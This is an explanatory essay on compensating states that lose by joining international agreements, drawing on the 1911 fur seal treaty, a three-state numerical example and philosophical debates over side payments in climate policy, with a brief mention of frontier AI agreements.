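# Compensating states that lose by joining an international agreement: principles, climate practice and frontier AI

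## Why some states must be paid to join an agreement

An international agreement can benefit the world overall but leave some of its members worse off. States that expect to lose can refuse to sign, so those that expect to gain sometimes pay them to join. Economists call this a side payment or transfer. It can consist of money, goods, technology or access, given in return for joining an agreement or complying with it. Side payments have helped states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, are common in climate diplomacy, and have accompanied some decisions to give up nuclear weapons. An agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) faces the same difficulty, because some states would give up much more than others.

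One of the clearest early cases concerns sealskins.

### The fur seal bargain of 1911

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of the year at sea. In the early twentieth century, the United States owned the Pribilof Islands, Russia owned the Commander Islands and Japan owned Robben Island, each with its own herd. Canada, for which Britain negotiated, had no breeding island. Canadian and Japanese crews hunted the seals in open water.

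Hunting at sea wasted seals. According to *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the US ocean agency NOAA, a hunter who shot a female in effect killed three animals: the female, the pup waiting on shore and the embryo she carried. NOAA Fisheries' *Fur seal harvest on St. Paul Island* reports that many other seals escaped wounded or sank, and puts the Pribilof herd at a low of 216,000 in 1912. On land, hunters could pick out young males that the herd could spare. A ban on sealing at sea would therefore increase the total number of skins but leave Canada with none.

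A first attempt at a ban failed because Britain would not join. The note *North Pacific Sealing Convention* records that the United States, Japan and Russia agreed on the ban in 1897, at a conference Britain had declined to attend. Their *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* could take effect only if Britain joined.

The treaty that succeeded, the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, was signed in July 1911. All four powers gave up sealing at sea north of the thirtieth parallel. In return, the United States and Russia each promised 15% of the skins from their yearly catch on land to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan, which had a sealing fleet and a small herd, promised 10% of its land catch to each of the other three. The United States also advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each, to be recovered by keeping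 back some of their skins. It guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in any year when it stopped the killing altogether, which it could also recover later, with 4% interest. It owed neither skins nor money if the herd fell below 100,000. Because Canada was paid in skins, it stood to earn more if the ban worked and the herd grew.

The herd recovered. NOAA Fisheries puts its peak on the Pribilofs at about 2.2 million, lasting through the 1940s to the early 1950s. An older estimate, in NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961), has it growing from about 200,000 to 1.5 million in some 40 years. *Conservation Plan for the Eastern Pacific Stock of Northern Fur Seal* (Musbach, Brost and colleagues, 2024) reports that the catch on land also grew, from 15,862 seals in 1923 to 95,016 in 1941. The ban at sea was not the only cause of the recovery, since Congress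 also stopped the commercial killing on land until 1917, and afterwards the government took only non-breeding males. The recovery did not last. Japan gave notice in October 1940 that it was withdrawing, and the convention ended the next year. Under a later convention, managers killed about 315,000 females between 1956 and 1968 to try to increase the yield, but the increase never came. The stock that includes the Pribilof herd now numbers roughly 627,000.

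It is hard to be sure how far the payments in sealskins persuaded states to sign. By 1911 the herd had shrunk so much that the fleets had less to give up than in 1897, and NOAA's history emphasizes revulsion at the slaughter. But Canada had no breeding island and would no longer be able to hunt the seals, so the skins were all it could gain from a larger herd.

### Why the losers have a veto

Before any of this, the United States had tried to act without the other states' consent. It declared the eastern Bering Sea closed to sealers of every nation, but foreign crews kept hunting offshore, and international law offered no means of stopping them. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for making and applying treaties, names free consent among the principles that states universally recognise. Under Article 34, a treaty gives a third state (one that is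 not a party) neither duties nor rights unless that state consents (United Nations, 1980). Under Article 35, a third state must accept any duty in writing.

In *Against Consent*, the legal scholar Andrew Guzman (2012) argues that because every state can withhold its agreement, only changes that benefit every affected state can pass. The consent requirement blocks harmful rules, as intended, but it also blocks rules that would greatly help most states and hurt a few. In one of his examples, an upstream state may pollute a river unless international law forbids it, and the downstream state can bribe, cajole, coerce or shame it into stopping. Because the law initially permits the pollution, the upstream state has the stronger bargaining position.

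Guzman does not think concessions to reluctant states go far enough. He wants governments to give more weight to "soft law", the non-binding norms that international organisations and tribunals issue. That may help a little, but a state facing a heavy loss can ignore soft law, just as it can refuse to join an agreement. There are exceptions to the rule of consent, such as the binding decisions of the UN Security Council, but Guzman finds them too weak to solve the problem in most cases.

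An agreement has to meet what economists call the participation constraint: each state must expect to be at least as well off inside the agreement as outside it. *International Paretianism* (Posner and Weisbach 2013) defends this condition as a test for any treaty. The comparison covers everything that comes with membership. Guzman notes that most developing countries would rather have done without the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property. They accepted them because they could not join the organisation otherwise. Membership served as a side payment for accepting the rules, but compliance with them has been a persistent problem.

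Negotiators can also overlook the option of paying. According to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the United States and Canada spent years of their long dispute over Pacific salmon negotiating only how many fish each side could catch. The two countries had very unequal stakes in the shared stocks, yet each was to benefit only from its own harvest, and nobody seriously considered side payments.

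### Three states and a surplus

Suppose three states, North, East and South, are considering an agreement. Each would bear a compliance cost, which is what it gives up by doing what the agreement requires, before counting any benefit it receives. Each would also benefit from all three complying. All figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Benefit | Compliance cost | Net result | Net result if North pays East 30 |
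|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 75 | 20 | +55 | +25 |
| East | 10 | 40 | −30 | 0 |
| South | 30 | 10 | +20 | +20 |
| Total | 115 | 70 | +45 | +45 |

Gains and losses in the example are measured against a baseline, the situation without the agreement. Here the baseline is that no state acts, because the benefits in the table depend on all three complying, and a state that complied alone would bear its full cost and get a benefit smaller than that cost. The baseline is therefore zero for every state. Baselines for real agreements are rarely so simple. In 1911, for instance, the Canadian sealers' baseline was whatever they could still have taken from a collapsing herd, which was surely less than they had taken in their best years.

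East's compliance cost is 40 and it receives 10 in benefits from the agreement, so its net compliance loss is 30. East will not join unless a payment covers that loss. The surplus, the total benefits to all parties minus their total compliance costs, is 115 − 70 = 45.

Whether payments can bring everyone in depends on the surplus. Write *b* for a state's benefit, *c* for its compliance cost and *t* for the transfer it receives (negative if it pays). With a baseline of zero, the participation constraint for each state is

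*b* − *c* + *t* ≥ 0.

When the three constraints are added together, transfers between members cancel out, because what one receives another has paid. What remains is the surplus, total benefits minus total costs, which must be at least zero. Conversely, if the surplus is zero or more, the winners gain enough to cover the losers' losses, and some set of payments will satisfy everybody. North and South together gain 75 and East loses 30, so the surplus is 45. If compliance cost East 90 instead, East would need 80 to join, but the winners would still have only 75 between them. No set of payments could then satisfy all three, because the agreement's total costs would exceed its total benefits.

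A positive surplus only makes a deal possible. It does not determine how to divide the 45 that remains after East receives its 30, or who should pay the 30. The calculation also assumes that East gets only the baseline if it stays out, but East might do better by free-riding, that is, by letting the other two go ahead and benefiting from the results.

Stating losses in dollars also assumes that money can make up for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes a dispute over whether other goods can make up for every kind of loss. Money can replace a flooded house if wealth and income are all that matter, but if people's lives are bound up with a particular place, no sum can replace it. A state facing the second kind of loss might not join at any price, and writing "40" in the table would hide that.

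### Gains that could be shared and gains that are

Economists have two tests for whether a change is an improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Without a payment, the agreement in the example fails this test because East loses 30. A change passes the looser Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do so. The agreement passes this test because North and South gain 75, which is more than the 30 East loses.

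Within a country, passing the Kaldor-Hicks test can be enough for a government to act. If it finds that a new railway is worth more than it costs, it can build the line without compensating the neighbours for the noise, because they have no veto. East, however, can refuse to join a treaty. If a treaty passes only this test, the states it harms will stay out, so the compensation that a domestic cost-benefit study can leave hypothetical must be paid. Once North pays East 30, the agreement becomes an actual Pareto improvement, though East is only as well off as before.

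This holds for states, which are the parties that sign, but not necessarily for the people in them. The fur seal convention assigned its shares of skins to governments. On the Pribilofs, the seals were killed and skinned by the Unangax̂, the Aleut people whom Russian traders had brought there by force. Musbach and colleagues describe their labour under both Russian and American rule as enslavement. The four governments could each gain from the convention without it making these people any better off.

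### Justice when some will not do their part

If East ought to comply anyway, whether to pay it is a question for what John Rawls called non-ideal theory. Ideal theory works out what justice would require if everyone did their part, and non-ideal theory asks what to do when some will not. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, points out that when someone defaults on a duty, either the people it protects must get less than their due or others must carry more than their fair share. He lists six possible responses for climate policy, from settling for a weaker target to changing the incentives of those who hold back. A side payment seems to combine two of them, since the payer takes on an extra burden and the reluctant state gets a new reason to act. Svoboda (2017), in *The Ethics of Climate Engineering*, proposes that a policy of this sort must be politically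 feasible, likely to work and morally permissible. He takes permissible to mean roughly that the policy's moral benefits are in proportion to its moral costs and that it compares well with the other feasible and effective options. A non-ideal agreement is one designed for a world in which some parties will not do what justice requires, and it falls short of full justice for that reason. A side payment to East does not fit this description if East has no duty to bear the 40 in the first place, because the payment then does not make up for any failure on East's part.

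The word "disadvantaged" has two senses that are easily confused. A state can be disadvantaged in the everyday sense of being poor, or it can be a disadvantaged party to a particular agreement, meaning that the agreement would leave it worse off without compensation. A rich state can be a disadvantaged party. Britain was among the richest powers in 1911, and it still collected skins and an advance on behalf of Canada's sealers. In the example, East is richer than South, but East is the disadvantaged party because it needs 30 to join, while South gains 20. If South had to contribute to that 30, a poor state would be paying a richer one.

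## Choosing the rule: how much a losing party should get

In the three-state example, any payment to East between 30 and 75 can leave all three states at least as well off as before. A compensation rule determines how much of the surplus of 45 goes to East. Under some rules drawn from theories of justice, East would receive less than 30, and under one it could even have to pay.

### Covering the loss or the whole cost

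The smallest of these payments, 30, returns East to 0. This follows the restoration rule, under which a party gets its net compliance loss and no more. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick similarly defines "full compensation" as a payment that leaves a person no worse off than he would have been without the loss. Nozick also expects the loser to take reasonable steps to limit the damage. If East could cut its loss from 30 to 25 by retraining its workers, the others would owe it 25 whether or not it retrained them.

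Restoration suits the payers, who keep the whole surplus and have a smaller bill to defend at home. But it leaves East indifferent to joining, and if East's costs turn out to be 42 instead of 40, it has joined at a loss. Even Posner and Weisbach, who want a climate treaty that every state has an interest in signing, ask for slightly more. In a passage of their 2010 book that Bernstein (2015) quotes in *Climate Change and Justice*, they require that all states "believe themselves better off". A payment of exactly 30 fails that test, so in practice restoration has to mean paying slightly more than the loss, such as 31.

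The rule also does nothing to reduce existing inequality. A poor state that loses by an agreement ends as poor as it began, while the payers come out ahead. Because payment depends on the loss and not on wealth, poor states can end up paying rich ones. Bernstein reports that Posner and Weisbach expect this in climate policy. Climate change would harm some rich states relatively little, and they may demand payment before they accept deep cuts in emissions. Posner and Weisbach would accept such payments if the best treaty depended on them.

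A more generous rule covers East's full compliance cost. East then gets 40, keeps the 10 it gains from the agreement, and ends at +10. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy provides part of the reasoning by separating who should act on climate change from who should bear the cost. One might think, for instance, that developing countries should use clean technology and others should pay for it, or even that a state has no duty to act unless others pay some or all of its costs. The entry presents these as possible positions and does not derive a rule from them for compensating states that lose from a treaty.

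There is also a practical argument for paying the full cost. The price of a cleaner factory appears on an invoice, whereas the value of cleaner air to East is an estimate that East has a reason to keep low. The fund set up under the ozone treaty comes close to this rule by paying "agreed incremental costs".

But the rule cannot apply to everyone. The three states have total costs of 70, and if each could claim its own costs back, nobody would be left to pay. South would collect 10 even though it gains 20 from the agreement without compensation. So the rule needs a second principle to decide which states qualify. The rule also gives East 10 more than its loss. That is the amount East happens to gain from the agreement, and it isn't obvious why East should get 10 extra rather than 5 or 20.

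### Splitting the surplus

Nozick gives a reason for paying more than restoration. Suppose a buyer would pay up to a certain sum for the right to do something to another person, the seller, who would accept less. Both can gain at any price in between. If the buyer may act without agreement and pay full compensation afterwards, the price is always the lowest the seller would have accepted, and the buyer takes all the gains. Nozick calls this division "unfair and arbitrary". He would rather let the two sides negotiate, and thinks they will usually reach a higher price.

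He offers no formula for a fair price and doubts that anyone has found one. The best-known candidate comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would have without a deal. The idea extends to three parties. If *g* stands for a state's gain over the baseline, the Nash bargaining solution maximises

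*g*(North) × *g*(East) × *g*(South).

When the states can transfer money freely and value each extra dollar equally, their gains add up to the surplus of 45. A product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each state gains 15, and the product is 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375. Gains of 20, 10 and 15 would give a product of 3,000. Under restoration, the product is zero because East gains nothing.

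East needs a payment of 45 to move from −30 to +15. North pays 40, which takes it from +55 to +15, and South pays 5, which takes it from +20 to +15.

Nash started from four conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. The parties should leave no gains unclaimed, and parties in identical positions should get identical results. The outcome should not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, and it should stay the same if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. He proved that only the rule of choosing the outcome with the largest product of gains meets all four conditions.

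But none of them concerns need or past conduct. If North is as rich as East, South is the poorest of the three states, yet it still has to pay 5 so that East can have 15. Nash's solution also tends to give less to a party that is more afraid of ending with nothing, which is hard to defend as fair when the party is afraid because it is poor.

The result also depends on how many parties negotiate. If North and South negotiate as a single bloc, an equal split gives each of the two bargainers 22.5. East then gets 52.5, although no cost or benefit has changed. "Equal division" therefore does not determine a single payment, and East would have good reason to prefer negotiating with a bloc.

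The main reason to share the surplus is to give East a stake in the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, East would lose 15 a year with a payment of 45, but nothing with a payment of 30. A share of the surplus also leaves room for error, since East's costs could rise from 40 to 54 and it would still be ahead. Sharing may also appear fairer. Bernstein points out that many people judge their state's interests by religious or cultural values as well as by welfare. They could reject a treaty that leaves their state slightly richer if they find its terms insulting.

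### Paying a state to stop something dangerous

Nozick's argument for a higher price applies to what he calls productive exchange, in which the buyer is better off because the seller exists, as a customer is with a baker. Somebody who pays a neighbour not to harm him is no better off than if the neighbour did not exist. Nozick thinks the seller in such a case has no claim to a share of the gains. A blackmailer may charge only for what he loses by staying silent. A writer who comes across a secret may ask for the royalties he would lose by leaving it out of his book, but not for the highest price the subject of the secret would pay.

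If East's pollution harms North and South, they are paying East to stop harming them, and on this reasoning a share of the surplus looks too generous. Nozick considers activities that only *might* harm others. His principle of compensation requires those who forbid a risky activity for their own safety to compensate for the disadvantage they impose, though not necessarily for the whole loss.

His example is a driver with epilepsy. The driver might never hurt anyone, but others may forbid him to drive because he is more dangerous than most drivers. In a society built around cars, the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage, so the people it makes safer have to pay for the taxis or chauffeur he needs to make up for it.

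Suppose taxis cost the driver $3,000 a year more than his car did, and he also has to give up a courier job that paid $4,000 a year more than his next best job. Full compensation would be $7,000 a year. Nozick's principle covers only the $3,000, because the ban takes away the driver's ability to get about, which almost everyone has. Losing the courier job makes him worse off, but he can still earn a living, and Nozick says that losing one's most profitable option is no disadvantage compared with the normal situation. For the same reason, a manufacturer that has to stop using an unusually dangerous process can claim nothing if it has other profitable ones.

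Nozick argues that the others may have a right to ban the activity on condition that they compensate the driver. This is his reply to the objection that they either have a right to ban it, and so owe nothing, or have no such right, and so should leave the driver alone.

Handfield's *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* sorts these cases into three groups, which carry over fairly well to treaties. When the exchange is productive, the others owe the price that bargaining would have produced. A country whose forests absorb other countries' carbon might claim this much. When somebody takes up a dangerous activity purely to sell a promise to stop, such as a government that plans a coal plant only to be paid for cancelling it, the others owe nothing. In between are people with their own reason for the activity, like the driver, or a country that burns coal because it needs the electricity.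 The others owe them compensation for disadvantage only.

To apply the principle to East, we have to split its net loss of 30. Suppose 12 comes from more expensive household electricity, which nearly every state provides, and 18 comes from closing its most profitable export industry while others stay open. The principle compensates East for the 12, leaving it at −18. This split is invented, and a real one would be hard to establish. Nozick admits that he has no theory of disadvantage. Handfield suggests that Nozick needs an objective standard, closer to a market price than to the person's own sense of loss, but does not claim to have worked one out either. Two governments could argue for years about whether an export industry is a normal part of national life.

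A larger difficulty is that Nozick is explaining when people may impose a ban on somebody who has not agreed to it. Other states normally cannot impose one on East, which would refuse to join at −18. They might use his principle to work out what they owe East, but not to predict what East will accept.

The principle can also produce awkward results between rich and poor countries. A chapter on libertarian climate ethics published by E-International Relations applies it to emissions cuts. Rich countries such as the United States face less harm from climate change than poorer ones such as India, so they benefit less from cuts, and poor countries would have to compensate them. The chapter treats this conclusion as absurd enough to count against the argument. But the absurdity comes partly from the chapter's loose version of the principle, which compensates anyone who bears a restriction without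 benefiting from it. Nozick's own version covers only disadvantages compared with the normal situation, and a rich country that can afford other sources of energy might face few of those.

### Starting from what East ought to bear

All these rules start from East's loss. Another approach is to work out what share of the total cost East should bear as a matter of justice, and to compensate it only for costs above that share. Writers on climate ethics mostly discuss three principles for dividing the cost.

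Under the polluter pays principle, states bear the cost in proportion to what they have emitted. If East has caused 60% of the pollution, its share of the total cost of 70 is 42. It bears its own cost of 40, owes the others 2, and ends at −32.

A common objection is that many of the people responsible for past emissions are dead, and that many didn't know and couldn't have known the harm they were doing. Mintz-Woo, in *Compensation Duties* (2023), gives the usual reply to the first point, that states outlive their citizens and can carry the duty. On the second, many philosophers think ignorance stopped being an excuse by about 1990, though this leaves earlier emissions unaccounted for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the worry that the poor may need to emit to reach a decent standard of living, but East is rich and could not use that defence.

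The beneficiary pays principle places the cost on those who have grown richer from the activities that caused the emissions, whether or not they emitted anything themselves. It covers gains from past pollution, not North's gain of 75 from the agreement. This avoids the problem of dead polluters, because their wealth passed to somebody. But that wealth is very hard to trace. Mintz-Woo observes that nobody keeps a bank account labelled "oil profits", and that the money passes from shareholders and employees to every shop they use. If East industrialised by burning coal, the principle would probably treat it much as the polluter pays principle does.

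The ability to pay principle assigns more of the cost to richer states. Suppose North and East are equally rich and should bear 30 each, while South bears 10. Complying costs East 10 more than its share, so North pays it 10, and East ends at −20. Supporters often compare the principle with progressive taxation, or with the duty to help someone who falls ill beside them at dinner. Kingston (2021), in *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle*, doubts that such comparisons will persuade people who think states owe each other less than neighbours do. He proposes a narrower version that applies only to goals states have already agreed to pursue together. This version is easier to defend to a sceptical government, but it does little to bring in a state that has not yet agreed to the goal.

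Some philosophers also object that being able to pay does not by itself create a duty to pay, and that the principle ignores how a state became rich. Mintz-Woo notes that a country that grew rich from renewable energy would have to pay, which could discourage the work that climate policy needs.

These principles can also require a larger payment than restoration would. If East were poor and had emitted very little, its fair share of the 70 might be only 5, and the others would then owe it 35. The payment is lower in the example because East is a rich polluter.

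Mintz-Woo defends a mixed rule, developed with Justin Leroux, called "polluter pays, then receives". Emissions harm most of the people they affect, but a few gain. Warming could improve grapes in Oregon or bring more tourists to Sweden, for example. Under the rule, polluters must pay for the harm they cause before they can collect from anyone who gained, and they can collect only from passive winners, such as a farmer whose grapes improve although he has changed nothing. A farmer who buys new land or changes his methods to suit the warmer climate keeps his profit, because he has earned it and because adapting to climate change requires such investment.

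Under this rule, East would get no compensation for the cost of cutting its emissions. It would pay for the damage those emissions do and could claim back part of any windfall they create. The rule can also conflict with restoration. If warming gives a country an unearned gain of 8 a year and an agreement stops the warming, restoration counts the 8 as part of that country's loss. Under Mintz-Woo's rule, the country would have owed that 8 to the polluters, provided they had first paid for the harm they caused.

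The table compares the results, in billions of dollars a year. It omits beneficiary pays and Mintz-Woo's rule because the example lacks the figures they require. The negative positions are where East would end up if it complied anyway. East can refuse, so the likely result in those rows is no agreement and zero for all three states. Restoration, full cost and equal division can all get East to join, and they differ by at most $15 billion a year.

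| Rule | Payment to East | East's final position | North and South together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | 30 | 0 | +45 |
| Full compliance cost | 40 | +10 | +35 |
| Equal division of the surplus | 45 | +15 | +30 |
| Nozick's principle, if 12 of the loss is disadvantage | 12 | −18 | +63 |
| Polluter pays, if East caused 60% of the pollution | −2 | −32 | +77 |
| Ability to pay, if East is as rich as North | 10 | −20 | +65 |

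## Whether it is unjust to pay states for doing their duty

Under the polluter pays principle, East should cut its pollution at its own expense, but North and South may have to pay East 30 or more a year to make the cuts. Many people find this offensive. Whether it is also unjust depends partly on who pays and partly on whether East had a right to pollute.

### A limit on what states will sign

Two American law professors, Posner and Weisbach, offer the best-known defence of such payments. Their principle, International Paretianism, is a version of the participation constraint in which each state judges for itself whether a treaty would leave it worse off. They proposed it in a 2010 book, *Climate Change Justice*, and several critics took it for a claim about fairness. Posner and Weisbach replied in 2013 that it is a "feasibility constraint" and not an ethical principle, because a treaty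 that states are sure to reject helps nobody, however just its terms.

Posner and Weisbach explain the idea with taxes. A government could ask people to report their incomes honestly, with no audits or penalties. This would be the best system if everyone complied, but people would hide their money. Audits are a nuisance that honest people would not need, but a tax with audits is better than one that nobody pays. Posner and Weisbach want treaty designers to reason in the same way, by first ruling out the treaties that states would reject and then choosing the best of the rest. They think writers on climate ethics often skip the first step. Some of these writers, for example, propose that every person should get an equal right to emit, but not an equal share of other countries' oil. Presumably they know that no state would agree to share its oil, yet they do not explain why states would agree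 to share emissions.

Under the principle, a state's interest is whatever the state takes it to be, which depends on the people who control the state. Posner and Weisbach use this standard rather than measuring citizens' welfare directly because they are predicting which treaties governments will sign, and governments often serve a few favoured groups. One of their examples is trade policy that protects some firms at everyone else's expense. They accept that a treaty can satisfy the principle and still have terrible consequences for many people. Weisbach has since called the word "Paretianism" a mistake, because it suggests that the individuals in each state must gain.

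Posner and Weisbach's evidence is the treaties that states have made. Most deal with routine matters such as extradition, taxation and embassies, where each government gets something in return. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, they say, passed a strict American cost-benefit test. Human rights treaties are a possible exception because they restrict the governments that sign them. But the research Posner and Weisbach cite suggests that liberal democracies rarely had to change anything, and opted out of the clauses that would have required it. Authoritarian states joined in return for bribes or under threat, and then mostly ignored the treaties. The states that did change were new democracies whose governments wanted to lock in liberal rights. International institutions also nearly always give a reluctant state a way out, such as a veto or the right to withdraw.

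This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because treaties need consent, so almost any treaty will look like something its members wanted, even one that a government signed out of conviction at great sacrifice. A state that joins under threat may also end up worse off than before the threat, which fits the principle only if the threat counts as part of the status quo. Still, large uncompensated sacrifices for foreigners seem to be rare in treaties, and it is reasonable to ask anyone who expects one to explain why this time would be different.

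The principle also leaves open who gets the surplus. A state that cares only about itself will want as much of it as it can get. Posner and Weisbach call this a coherent objection to relying on fairness to divide the surplus, and say they do not know whether it is correct. They raise the possibility that voters will punish a leader for a treaty that makes them worse off, but not for one that brings them a smaller gain than they could have had. A well-meaning leader would then have some room to be generous.

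### When the poor pay the rich

The payments are much harder to defend when they would go to the richest state. Posner and Sunstein (2008), in *Global Warming and Social Justice*, assume that the world would gain from an agreement to cut emissions, but that the best agreement for the world would leave the United States worse off. In their example, a worldwide carbon tax of $70 a ton would cost Americans a lot because they emit so much per head, while warming would do them comparatively little damage. The United States might prefer a tax of $30, or even $10. In the estimates they use, 2.5°C of warming costs India 4.93% of its GDP and Africa 3.91%, but the United States only 0.45%, and Russia gains 0.65%. They describe these figures as suggestive at best.

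If the United States loses by the best climate treaty, somebody has to compensate it, and the states with the most to gain are those most exposed to warming. Budolfson (2021), in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, attributes this conclusion to Sunstein as well as to Posner and Weisbach. Kelleher, in *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*, a review of their 2010 book, quotes its statement that the best treaty "could well require side payments to rich countries like the United States". The payers would be very poor and vulnerable countries such as Bangladesh, which is the book's example.

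The three-state example allows something similar. South, the poorest of the three, could pay 15 of East's 30 and still be 5 ahead.

Posner and Sunstein accept that rich people should help poor people, but consider emissions cuts a clumsy way to do it. The cuts mainly help people in the future, who will probably be richer than today's poor, and India might prefer cash it could spend on schools or health care. Posner and Weisbach add that rich states will give only so much to foreigners. If that amount is fixed, a treaty that costs them less leaves more for ordinary aid.

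Kelleher replies that this answers a different question. Someone can think that rich states should bear most of the cost of dealing with climate change, because they can best afford it, without expecting a climate treaty to cure world poverty. He also doubts that the winners could always pay the losers and still come out ahead. They could if we measure harm by what people would pay to avoid it or accept as compensation for it. A family with little money cannot pay much to avoid a flood, so its loss looks small on this measure. If we count lost years of healthy life instead, Kelleher sees no realistic way to balance costs and benefits so that no party ends up worse off than now.

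### Bribes, ransoms and protection money

The philosopher John Broome, who would shift the cost of cutting emissions to richer future generations, concedes that such schemes are unjust. In a passage that Budolfson quotes, he says that the people harmed by emissions "in effect bribe emitters not to harm them". Stephen Gardiner goes further in *The Threat of Intergenerational Extortion* (2017) and warns the present generation against becoming a "climate mafia". Protection money leaves both the shopkeeper and the racketeer better off than if the shop's windows were smashed, but only because the racketeer threatens something he has no right to do, and he can always come back for more.

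Posner and Weisbach say their principle assumes only that things will stay as they are unless states agree to change them, not that the status quo is legitimate. Posner and Sunstein question whether emitters are wrongdoers, because heating a house or driving a car adds almost nothing to global warming. This defence is weaker for a government that plans new coal plants.

The objection does not distinguish the demand for payment from the payment itself. A family that pays a ransom does not wrong the kidnapper's victim, and nobody concludes that the kidnapper deserved the money. Similarly, East may wrong the other states by demanding 30, but they may still be right to pay it if the alternative is worse. They should worry about how paying would affect everyone else's behaviour. Other states may start polluting so that they will be paid to stop. Members may also hold out for more than their loss,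 and Budolfson points out that every government would know that one large state could make the whole scheme fail by refusing.

The charge of extortion also fits only some disadvantaged parties. It does not fit Canada in 1911, whose crews had a legal right to hunt seals in open water, or a poor country that burns coal because it needs the electricity. It is most convincing against a rich state that knows what harm it does and could easily afford to stop. Even then, it matters whether North or South pays. If North pays, the agreement still rewards East, but the poorest victims do not finance the reward.

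### What a state wants

*Climate Change, Consequentialism, and the Road Ahead* (Jamieson 2013) raises a different objection, that International Paretianism either rules out almost nothing or is false. If a state may count anything as part of its interest, including justice or other people's freedom, then a treaty that costs it a fortune can still leave it better off "by its lights", and the principle amounts to little more than the claim that states sign treaties whose results they want. If a state's interest instead means its wealth, the principle is false, because governments fight expensive wars for democracy in remote countries. Jamieson also gives a smaller example from within the United States, where California spent $4 billion over 34 years to execute 13 prisoners.

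Posner and Weisbach answer that a state's interest can include moral aims, and that how far it does is a question of fact. Judging by history, they think states care mainly about wealth and security. This keeps the principle from being empty by turning it into a prediction. Jamieson agrees that a treaty has to be feasible, but says that their argument then rests entirely on the prediction and that they give little evidence for it. He would rather ask what influences particular governments, such as the strength of green ideas in Europe or the American suspicion of treaties. That seems more useful for anyone who has to set a payment. Under the principle, East must think itself better off, so North has to find out what East's government cares about before it can decide how much to offer.

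Moral aims can also make a treaty impossible. Posner and Weisbach discuss an Indian public that will reject any treaty that doesn't transfer wealth to India. If India asks for a large part of the surplus, the other states can pay and everyone still gains. If it asks for more than the whole surplus, there is no deal, just as the United States would refuse to spend $150 billion for $50 billion of climate benefits. In the three-state example, South could insist on ending at +40, leaving North and East 5 to share. If it insisted on +50, at least one of them would lose. Posner and Weisbach fear that arguments about justice lead states to demand more than the surplus, because the surplus is limited and there may be no limit to what people feel they are owed for a moral wrong.

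### What justice could still require

Bernstein argues that this case against justice in treaties applies only to equalising wealth. John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) instead proposes eight principles for relations between decent societies, including equal standing, keeping treaties, honouring human rights, and helping societies whose circumstances prevent them from governing themselves decently. Bernstein derives conditions for a climate treaty from these principles. The treaty must not allow warming that would drown low-lying countries, since no government could accept that and still protect its people's rights. It must aim to secure the material conditions every society requires to meet basic needs, and states should divide the remaining costs fairly. Powerful states should also not bargain unreasonably hard.

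Posner and Weisbach rely on duties too. Bernstein notes that they think states are obliged to join a climate agreement and not to free-ride. Any state that signs a treaty also counts on the others to keep their word when doing so no longer suits them, and self-interest alone gives them no reason to do so.

She makes allowances for politics as well. If negotiators cannot agree to hold warming to 1.5°C, she would have them accept the closest target they can agree on, perhaps 2°C, and pursue the rest by other means. Her conditions would probably forbid a payment from Bangladesh that left it unable to meet its people's basic needs, but they would not obviously forbid one rich state from paying another. She also predicts that a treaty built on fair terms would satisfy International Paretianism better than one built on welfare alone, because states would have less reason to reject it.

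### Are the payments feasible?

Budolfson thinks that payments from poor states to rich ones, though presented as a realistic plan, may not even be possible. In a standard economic model of climate change, the best global carbon tax leaves every region with lower output than doing nothing would until nearly 2100. Poor states would therefore lose money for decades even without paying anyone else. If every country starts with a loss, moving today's output between them cannot make them all better off.

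Governments could avoid this problem if they can shift the cost to later generations, for instance by saving less. But rich countries would then need nothing from Bangladesh, because they could compensate their present citizens at the expense of their own descendants, who will probably be richer. Budolfson allows for possible exceptions such as Russia and Canada, which might not lose enough from warming to make this worthwhile.

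He also argues that states' interests can change. A group of states could make joining worthwhile for a country that would otherwise stay out by putting tariffs on countries that refuse to cut emissions. That country might then join even if it ended up worse off than it is today. Side payments are therefore only one way to get a reluctant state to join. Tariffs, however, can start a trade war and work poorly against a state that trades little.

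Lefkowitz (2023), in *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty*, defends the principle against this sort of criticism. He argues that people are willing to sacrifice very little for foreigners, so a treaty that requires more of their governments will not pass. He also considers the objection that poor states would refuse to pay rich ones that had treated them unjustly. In the worst case, no treaty is feasible, because rich states reject any that requires a sacrifice from them and poor states reject all the others.

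Lefkowitz accepts that a treaty of this kind would let rich states exploit poor ones. He doubts that this would stop rich states from signing, because their citizens mostly know little about trade and investment treaties and judge them by their effects at home. He argues that even an exploitative treaty might leave the world less unjust than no treaty would. The reasoning is much the same as in the ransom case, except that here the burden falls on poor states.

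### Paying now and owing later

Paying a polluter today may also affect what it owes its victims later. *Backward-Looking Reparations Versus Forward-Looking Buyouts* (Pelc 2025) compares two kinds of climate fund. One would pay reparations to poor countries for the damage that rich countries' emissions have done. The other, which Pelc calls a buyout, would pay the people who stand in the way of cutting emissions, such as fossil fuel workers. An existing example of a buyout is the Amazon Fund, which Norway and Germany finance to compensate Brazilian farmers who would otherwise profit from clearing forest.

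The two funds pay opposite sides, but Pelc thinks they can serve the same purpose. Harm that nobody stops now becomes the basis for a later claim. Suppose East's pollution costs South 12 a year. Ten years of deadlock would do 120 of damage, for which South might spend decades seeking compensation. An agreement now would prevent that damage, and South could still claim for the damage East had already done.

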